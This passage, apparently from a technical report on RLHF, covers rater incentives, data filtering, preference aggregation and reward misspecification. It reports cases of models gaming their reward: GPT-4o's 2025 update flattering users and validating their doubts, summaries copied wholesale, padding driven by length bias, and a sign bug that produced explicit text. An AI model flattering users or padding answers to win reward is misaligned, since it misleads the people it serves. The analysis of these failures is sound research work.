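Developers can tie pay to gold questions or other hidden checks. A bonus gives raters a reason to be careful, but a pass mark limits how careful they need to be. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 answers and pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 80% right. A rater who is right 84% of the time will miss the bonus less than one time in 1,000, so working harder to reach 95% would add almost nothing to their expected pay.

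Liu, Cai and colleagues model this problem as a game in which the company announces a payment rule and the rater then chooses how much effort to put in. If effort were fixed, the randomness in the test result would fall exponentially as the number of checks n grew. But a rater who responds to the rule can use that greater certainty to reduce their effort closer to the minimum needed to pass. If the company adjusts the rule to keep effort at the level it wants, the randomness falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 then cuts the randomness by a little more than half.

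The company's loss, compared with an ideal case in which it could observe effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that payment rising steadily with measured quality does better when there are many checks. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks reduce it to about a quarter. They also prove that no payment rule can improve on that rate. This would favor paying a little more for each additional point of measured accuracy over offering one large bonus at a threshold.

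These results apply to a model in which raters dislike risk, understand the rule and choose their effort accordingly. The Prolific experiment offered everyone a bonus, so it cannot show how much the bonus improved their work. Money also doesn't reduce errors that effort cannot fix. Wen and colleagues' raters made such errors even though they earned more for correct judgments.

If a bonus depends on matching the researchers' answers, a rater who disagrees with them earns more by predicting their answer than by giving an honest one. The bonus then discourages independent judgments, which is a problem when the developer wants the ratings to serve as independent evidence.

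### Does removing weak raters or disputed ratings improve the model?

Developers often delete ratings they identify as unreliable. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose raters scored responses on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 people working through Scale AI supplied at least three ratings for each response. When the helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and then dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. About half of all the ratings were left out of the dataset.

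In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after these improvements and to 0.791 after the last step. Some of the increase may reflect better work, because the team also clarified its guidelines and had people review every rating at least twice. But removing the ratings that disagree most raises measured agreement even if the remaining ratings are no better. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three most similar votes produces 100% agreement even though the votes are random. The effect was weaker in HelpSteer2, because its scale had five points and only about a fifth of the samples received five ratings.

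*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar procedure for preference comparisons. The team kept the three closest judgments for each sample and excluded the sample from reward model training if these still differed by more than two points. It reasoned that either the task was too subjective or raters had missed something important, but excluding the sample treats these very different problems alike. The team did include the disputed samples in the public release.

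Disputed samples can make up a large part of a dataset. MultiPref has four ratings for each of 10,000 comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that its raters disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of cases, even after setting aside those in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Kappa was 0.268. Dropping all these cases would greatly improve the agreement figures but leave a reward model with little data on the questions that divide people.

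Higher agreement does not necessarily produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters marked with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

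Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. In a large vote with independent errors, adding raters to a pool whose members are each right 73% of the time improves the result as long as the added raters are right more than about 64% of the time. The weakest raters in the summarisation project matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, so even they probably contributed something. A reward model combines many weak signals in a similar way, though it is not a vote. Stiennon and colleagues had also tested and trained raters, and dismissed some, before they tried filtering. Filtering might help much more in an unscreened pool with many guessers.

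Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, though less directly. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model as a reward model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench. It scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, even though HelpSteer2 contains about a tenth as many comparisons. Anthropic had filtered its raters for HH-RLHF only lightly, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and rating scales, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

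Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, isolated filtering more carefully. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score both responses in every comparison, and kept the comparisons with the largest score gaps. They then trained new reward models on the selected data and used these to train policies. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's responses beat the ones that human raters had chosen. The table gives the best result for each way of reducing the data:

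| Policy | All comparisons | Random subset | Largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Filtering helped all three policies, and keeping 40% to 60% of the data gave the best results. Yet reward models trained on filtered and unfiltered data predicted human choices in the test set about equally accurately. This is compatible with Stiennon and colleagues' finding, because they measured reward model accuracy, while Lin and colleagues found the improvement in the policies.

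GPT-4 is a questionable judge of this experiment, however. When Lin and colleagues had it label a sample of the original comparisons, it matched the human label for 83% of the comparisons in the top 20% by score gap, and agreed much less often where the gaps were small. The filter therefore kept the comparisons on which GPT-4 and the human raters agreed most often. Policies trained on them might do well when GPT-4 judges them because the filter removed mistakes, or because it removed human preferences that GPT-4 does not share. To find out which, people who did not provide the original ratings would have to compare the policies' responses.

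## What is lost when many raters' preferences become one score?

Raters who understand a question the same way and judge carefully can still disagree because they want different things from a model. Quality checks cannot determine how to combine their answers, but a reward model still combines them into one score for each response. This step, called aggregation, follows some rule even if the developer never chose one.

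### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is any good. Response A says plainly that the plan will lose money. Response B gives the same verdict but also mentions the plan's strengths. Response C only praises the user's effort. Of 100 raters, 60 value frankness and rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40 value tact and rank B first, C second and A third. Every rater compares every pair and answers consistently, which gives these win rates:

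| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, and B beats C unanimously, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons ranks B first. If C's score is set to zero, A's is 1.24 and B's is 1.55. These scores imply that B should beat A 58% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. The model gives B a single score, so B's wins over C also raise its predicted chance of beating A.

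Training widens the gap. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and β is 0.1, the best policy writes B about 21 times as often as A. If the developer had never included C, the raters' opinions of A and B would not have changed, but the fitted gap would have been 0.41 in A's favour, and the best policy would have written A about 58 times as often as B.

A developer who wants to avoid responses that many people dislike could reasonably prefer B, because 40 raters rank A last and none rank B last. A developer who wants to follow the majority would prefer A. But B won because of the fitting procedure, and the developer may not know there was a choice to make.

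The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool, B ranks first when responses like C make up more than a fifth of the pool, and A ranks first when they make up less. The ranking of A and B could therefore reverse in the next round of ratings if the policy gradually stopped writing empty praise.

Paraphrases can have the same effect. A pool with four versions of A, four of B and one of C puts A first. Adding two rewordings of C raises C's share of the pool to 27% and puts B first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models naturally produce many near-copies of the same answer, and describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The scores then depend on how the developer chooses to measure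 similarity.

### The voting rule behind the scores

Ranking options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses this way whenever the data has *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in.

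The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Otherwise, changing that response's score would improve the fit. In the example, the fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, which averages to the correct 70%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

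The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. If some responses appear more often than others, the scores still follow average win rates, but results against frequent opponents count for more, as they did with C in the example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

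Real reward models don't meet the last condition because they score all responses with one set of parameters, so they can give a worse result than the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one. The proof covers reward models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights. As Halpern and colleagues explain, training has to find one set of weights for all comparisons, and the model can violate a unanimous preference if it conflicts with the weights that fit most of the other comparisons. Large reward models also learn their own features, which makes them more flexible, but later work found the same failure in some richer kinds of model.

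The Borda count also does not reflect how much a response matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would rather see something else. If the information causes each of them 1 unit of annoyance and gives each of the others 10 units of benefit, showing it produces an average gain of 1.2. If the benefit is only 2 units, showing it produces an average loss of 0.4. The vote is 80 to 20 against showing it in both cases.

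Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They also found that the ordinary fit does recover it when, roughly, the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition might hold for slips of attention, but it doesn't hold for the grant, which matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. But they warn that a method sensitive to strong feelings could favor the people with the most extreme preferences.

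Raters who understand the Borda count can manipulate it. In the business-plan example, if more than 20 of the 60 raters who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win. The false answers wouldn't involve A, so checking the A–B comparisons wouldn't reveal them.

### When no set of scores fits

When raters disagree, there may be no response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Each response has an average win rate of 50%, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is 67 to 33.

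Scores can also fail to fit preferences that do have a consistent order. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C 69% of the time, because the odds multiply. If A instead beats C 90% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but no three scores reproduce the percentages. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures this mismatch by how far the log-odds within each set of three responses are from adding up. The measure is zero only when some set of scores would fit exactly. More data or a larger model would not remove the mismatch.

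One way to handle cycles is to train on the win rates directly, without converting them into scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the circular case, this policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. In the business-plan example, it always writes A, because A beats both alternatives, so the 40 raters who put A last always get the response they ranked lowest. How often C appears in the data doesn't change the result. Exact copies of a response don't change it either, but near-copies can.

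Halpern and colleagues give another argument for Nash learning. Suppose every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and let η measure how reliably raters choose the response worth more to them. When η is large, standard RLHF without a KL penalty can, in the worst case, choose a policy whose average benefit is smaller than the best available by a factor of about η or more. Nash learning limits that factor to about η/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller one from one comparison per rater. These worst cases don't show how much benefit either method would lose on ordinary prompts. The possibility of a cycle also doesn't show that cycles are common in rating data.

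### Divided raters can look like indifferent ones

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that it can be impossible for a developer to discover groups among its raters from their comparisons. If half the raters love long responses and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every comparison between a longer and a shorter response splits 50–50. Raters who didn't care about length would produce the same data, and so would two groups with much milder tastes.

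The result applies when each rater makes only one two-way comparison, no matter how many raters there are. The analysis assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between raters. The impossibility also holds without this simplification, because one example with a simple reward is enough to prove it.

A third option can reveal the split. Imagine that the raters choose between a short, a medium and a long response. If the strong preferences in each group amount to 3 points of score per step in length, the medium response gets only about 5% of the choices. Indifferent raters would choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from economics, where researchers use similar models to study consumer choices, to show that one three-way choice per rater can identify the whole mixture. This positive result needs more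 assumptions than the negative one:

- The reward really is a weighted sum of known features.
- The responses vary enough on every feature to separate the possible kinds of rater.
- The prompts and responses a rater sees are unrelated to that rater's preferences.
- Extremely strong preferences are rare enough.

The third assumption would fail if raters wrote their own prompts, since people with different backgrounds ask about different subjects.

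Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters. Each rater had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. When raters chose between two options, the models produced by the group-finding method predicted the opposite personalities' preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, close to chance. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained separately on plentiful data with the correct personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so most of the practical problem remained even though the groups can be identified in principle.

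The impossibility is less of an obstacle for a developer who records who made each comparison, because those records contain information that no amount of anonymous data can replace. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors each judged hundreds of prompts, enough to distinguish someone who prefers the longer response 95 times out of 100 from someone who is indifferent to length. Chidambaram and colleagues note that recovering each person's exact weights could take as many varied comparisons as the reward model has features. A developer who only needs the mixture of rater types may need far fewer, and Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough under suitable assumptions.

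### When several responses are acceptable

Forced choices can also make raters appear to disagree. If two responses are equally good, raters who have to choose one may split evenly, as they would if half strongly favoured one response and half the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity between lasting differences among raters and ties that the format hides.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and had three language models each respond to every prompt. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged each prompt's responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason, and could accept all three or none. The question of when Malaysia became independent illustrates the problem. The Federation of Malaya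 became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed only in 1963, and either year may seem right depending on where a person lives.

After filtering, the study had 107 prompts and 963 judgments. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 pairings of participant and prompt (70%). Chua and colleagues then picked the response with the most approvals on each prompt. The response in one of the three positions was picked on only 14 prompts, though a majority accepted it on 73. They conclude that choosing a single winner discards responses that most people would accept.

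The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent 65% chance, regardless of the response, at least two of the three responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts. The stricter count is similar, with all three participants accepting at least two responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority, but the totals cannot show that participants shared a view of which responses were acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence of a shared view. For example, two of three participants accepted a response about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against a person's job.

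The study also doesn't show what RLHF would have done with these judgments. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, which would have given the second-best response a lower score, though perhaps only slightly lower, rather than discarding it. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for first place, so a good reward model might have scored them alike. The loss would come later, if a weak KL penalty let the policy respond to a small difference in score by almost always producing the higher-scoring response. And when two responses are both acceptable but one is clearly better, little is lost by training the model to write the better one.

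### What the alternatives optimise

Researchers have proposed several other ways to handle disagreement, which the table applies to the business-plan example. For the methods that depend on strength of feeling, the assumed values are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C in the frank group, and 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C in the tactful group.

| Method | What it optimises | Result in the example | What it gives up |
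|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | Average win rate | B | Strength of feeling, and independence from which responses raters compare |
| Majority labels | Number of head-to-head majorities won | A | The size of each majority |
| Distributional reward, cautious version | A response's score when conditions are unfavourable to it | B | Good responses that divide people |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The reward of the worst-off group | B 71% of the time, A 29% | Average reward, and any role for group size |
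| Jury learning | The verdict of a panel that the developer specifies | Depends on the panel | Neutrality about whose views count |
| Separate models | Each group's own reward | A for one group, B for the other | A single model for everyone |

Majority labels are the simplest change because the developer only has to replace several votes with one. But a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote then produce the same label, so the developer can't tell from the labels where people disagree. Ali and colleagues' experiment showed that using majority labels can noticeably change the trained model.

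A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the standard used for each comparison. The researchers measured how often it scored a harmful response to a manipulative prompt above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time, and one version of the distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13.4% when they used the score at the bottom 1% of the range. With that low score, the distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

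The cautious score helps here because a harmful but useful response does well by one standard and badly by the other. The same caution would penalise a true statement that a minority of raters disliked. The method also can't detect every disagreement. If half the raters love long responses and half hate them, comparisons between long and short responses split evenly, and a distributional model can fit those results equally well with a wide or a narrow range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues evaluated only reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on the cautious score would behave.

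MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a reward model for each group and then maximises the lowest reward among the groups. In the example, both groups receive an average value of 0.71 from the resulting mixture of A and B. Always writing B would give the frank group 0.60 and the tactful group 1, for a higher overall average of 0.76. Group size makes no difference, so a group of one rater in 100 would influence the policy as much as a group of 40.

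This method also has to compare rewards between groups, which it can't do from raters' comparisons alone. Only differences in score affect predictions, so raising every score in one group by the same amount could change which group counts as worst off without contradicting any rating. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising regret, the gap between what a group gets and what it would get from its own best policy. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change that gap, though groups may still use the scale differently.

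They tested the approach on simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed national opinion polls. Training one policy to limit the largest regret reduced it to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. The advantage of separate models for each group was less clear. They predicted preferences more accurately than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurately for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). The drawback of learning mainly from one group's data may outweigh the benefit of a better match. A developer would also need a way to tell which model suits a new user.

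Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, predicts how each individual rater would label an item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system reports the verdict that jury would probably reach. This makes the choice of whose views count visible and easy to change. The method works only if the system can predict individuals well, and a rater's demographic group is often a poor guide to that person's ratings. A jury with two seats for a small group could therefore repeat the opinions of the few members who happened to be in the rater pool.

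### Is disagreement a vote or noise?

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, to help decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that every training objective based on preferences implies some collective decision rule. Even a developer that uses the standard loss only by convention is therefore using the Borda count, or something close to it.

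Social choice theory offers no rule without drawbacks. In the business-plan example, removing C changes the ranking of A and B, although nobody changed their mind about either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for ranking three or more options will sometimes let views about a third option affect the ranking of two others, unless the rule ignores a unanimous preference, fails to produce a ranking for some sets of opinions or always follows one person. The developer therefore has to decide which fault matters least, which depends on values as well as mathematics. The *Axioms* paper states requirements, such as respect for unanimity, that a developer can check a method against before using it.

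A developer can reply that if it hired raters only to apply its own specification, the first of Coyne's three roles, they aren't voters and it doesn't owe dissenters a share of the outcome. A rule that protected minority opinions would then protect mistakes. The right method is whichever one best estimates what the specification requires, for instance by giving more weight to reliable raters.

This reply is sound where the specification settles the question, as it might on whether a response should contain a medical disclaimer. It is weaker where the specification uses words such as "helpful" or "respectful" that raters must interpret. Raters then supply part of the standard, and the aggregation rule determines whose interpretation the model learns. A more detailed specification would leave fewer such questions to raters, but its writers would make more of the value choices.

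The mathematical problem remains even if the developer treats disagreement as noise. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the right order if raters' errors are similar for every response, but it can get the order wrong otherwise. Suppose the specification calls for frank answers and ranks A first, B second and C third. If 40 of 100 raters misread it and reward tact instead, the developer gets the same votes as in the example, and the fitted reward model puts B first even though the other 60 raters applied the specification correctly.

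## How can the reward function be specified wrongly?

A developer can train a model to do the wrong thing even with careful raters and a sensible rule for combining their votes. Someone has to write the raters' instructions, choose which other signals to add and how much each counts, decide which prompts each signal applies to, and turn these decisions into code. Mistakes are possible at each step. Fitting the reward model can add another error, because the labels do not show which features of a response the raters based them on.

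### Instructions that don't match the final test

InstructGPT's raters prioritized helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final test. Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Prioritizing these in training would have required them to decide when the model should override a user's request, a question they left to future work.

The training instructions and those used in the final test would favour the same response to most prompts. Suppose they agree on 95 prompts out of 100 and disagree on the other five, where the user wants something harmful or untrue. A model that learned the training instructions perfectly would fail the final test on those five, but the failures would hardly lower its average score over all 100 prompts.

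InstructGPT's training made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It became more truthful where that served the user. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

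Whether a response does harm depends on how someone uses it. Toxic text, for example, can help to train a filter that detects toxic text. OpenAI at first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful," but dropped the question because raters saw only the prompt and the response, and answering required too much speculation. It asked instead about specific features, such as violent content. Those questions were easier to answer, but they did not settle what the model should do with a harmful request.

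Instructions can also omit a criterion. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, told raters to penalise inaccurate and redundant summaries but said nothing about copying. That omission may help explain the copying described earlier, which reached 71% of sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Copying was a good way to meet the stated criteria. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for models that had learned by imitating existing summaries. Raters also preferred the copied summaries to the datasets' reference summaries, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news.

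InstructGPT's reward did not encourage the model to keep skills that GPT-3 already had. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI added a term to the training objective that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text well. This greatly reduced the declines, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, since it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on two of the reading tests.

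### Signals with the wrong weights

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

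OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. A candid answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

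candid = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w = 0.6 − 0.4w

flattering = 0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.4 + 0.5w

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. At a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores 0.52 and the flattering answer 0.50. At 25%, the candid answer scores 0.50 and the flattering answer 0.525.

The threshold also depends on how far apart the two answers score on each signal. Suppose another change to training reduces the candid answer's lead on the main reward from 0.2 to 0.1. The threshold then falls to 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. If approval's weight was originally 10%, the candid answer would still win if the developer made only this change, or only raised approval's weight to 20%. If the developer made both changes, the flattering answer would win, although testing each change separately would have found no problem.

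For the same reason, the weights in a configuration file can be misleading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that raw scores from a reward model can have an arbitrary scale. Doubling the approval scores would affect the choice between the two answers in the same way as doubling approval's weight relative to the main reward. Developers therefore often put scores on a common scale before using them. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, adjusted their reward model so that its scores on the starting model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

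Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

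The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattering people will score better on a test that counts approval.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. By this account, the reward gave short-term feedback too much weight and also had the wrong target, since a user can sincerely like a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

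OpenAI did not publish the weights or report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. Its explanation is plausible, and the company had evidence that outsiders lack, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

### A reward that spread beyond its purpose

Developers sometimes intend a reward to apply only in certain conversations. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward also taught the models to mention goblins.

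OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, when ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company traced much of it to users of the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin." On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality.

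OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing responses written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature-word responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, and the percentage does not show how much higher the scores were. A goblin metaphor is one way to be playful, so the preference was not an obvious malfunction.

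The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the same model writes all the other responses, and training on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on others. As creature words became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. For example, if mentions rose tenfold in both settings, from 1 in 1,000 responses to 1 in 100 with the instructions and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without them, the habit would have spread beyond Nerdy responses but still be 100 times as common in them.

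OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which contained creature words, so the model wrote those words more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. Later models could therefore learn to use these words from the examples, even without a reward for it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

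To address each part of this loop, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool, without changing the trained model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

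The evidence for the spread is good but not conclusive. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found them in data it later reused, but it did not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI was also looking for an unusual word, which is easy to count. If a reward made a model slightly too reassuring, that tendency could spread in the same way, but no simple search would find it.

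### A reversed sign

Even a well-designed reward can fail if the code that computes it contains a mistake. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a happy tone, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received the highest reward for the text raters would like least.

A reversed sign would usually have produced gibberish. The intended objective was r − β × KL, in which the KL penalty kept the text close to natural language. Reversing the whole objective gives −r + β × KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals of that term cancelled out and left −r − β × KL. The policy was therefore trained to write the worst text it could while remaining fluent.

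The raters' instructions made sexually explicit text the worst kind by telling them to treat it as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the story's opening was innocent. The raters had made no mistake, and the reward model had learned their preferences well enough to identify what they most disliked, so better ratings would have made the result worse.

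In the egg example, the best policy with β = 0.1 wrote the short answer 59,049 times as often as the long one. According to the formula for the best policy, reversing the sign of the reward would make it favour the long answer by the same factor.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater halt a training run, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull the Andon cord to stop the production line. This would help most with failures that are obvious to anyone who reads the output. It would have helped less with GPT-4o, whose flattering answers many test users seemed to like.

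### How a reward model comes to favour length

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong thing even when the ratings are accurate and the code has no bugs. Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the link between reward and length from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), found that longer responses were over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, which allows a reward model to learn length as a substitute for quality.

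This can happen even if raters do not care about length. Suppose they always choose the better response, which is the longer one in 60% of comparisons because thorough answers often take more words. Apart from length, the reward model's evidence points to the better response only 70% of the time, regardless of which one is longer.

If that evidence favours the longer response, the chance that that response is better is 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 78%. If the evidence favours the shorter response, the chance is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 61%, that the shorter one is better. The Bradley–Terry model fits both figures by giving the longer response a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, in every comparison.

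The length bonus makes the reward model more accurate on responses like those in the training data. It becomes harmful when the policy trains on it, because the policy can add words without adding content, and length then stops being a sign of quality. If the starting model was equally likely to write a concise answer and a padded one, and both would score the same without the bonus, the best policy with β = 0.1 writes the padded answer about 58 times as often as the concise one.

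A reward model that judges quality better depends less on length. When its other evidence is right 70% of the time, that evidence moves the score gap by 0.85 points, about twice the length bonus. At 95% accuracy, the shift is 2.94 points, about seven times the bonus. Better reward models may therefore reduce the dependence on length without a special correction, but they do not remove it.

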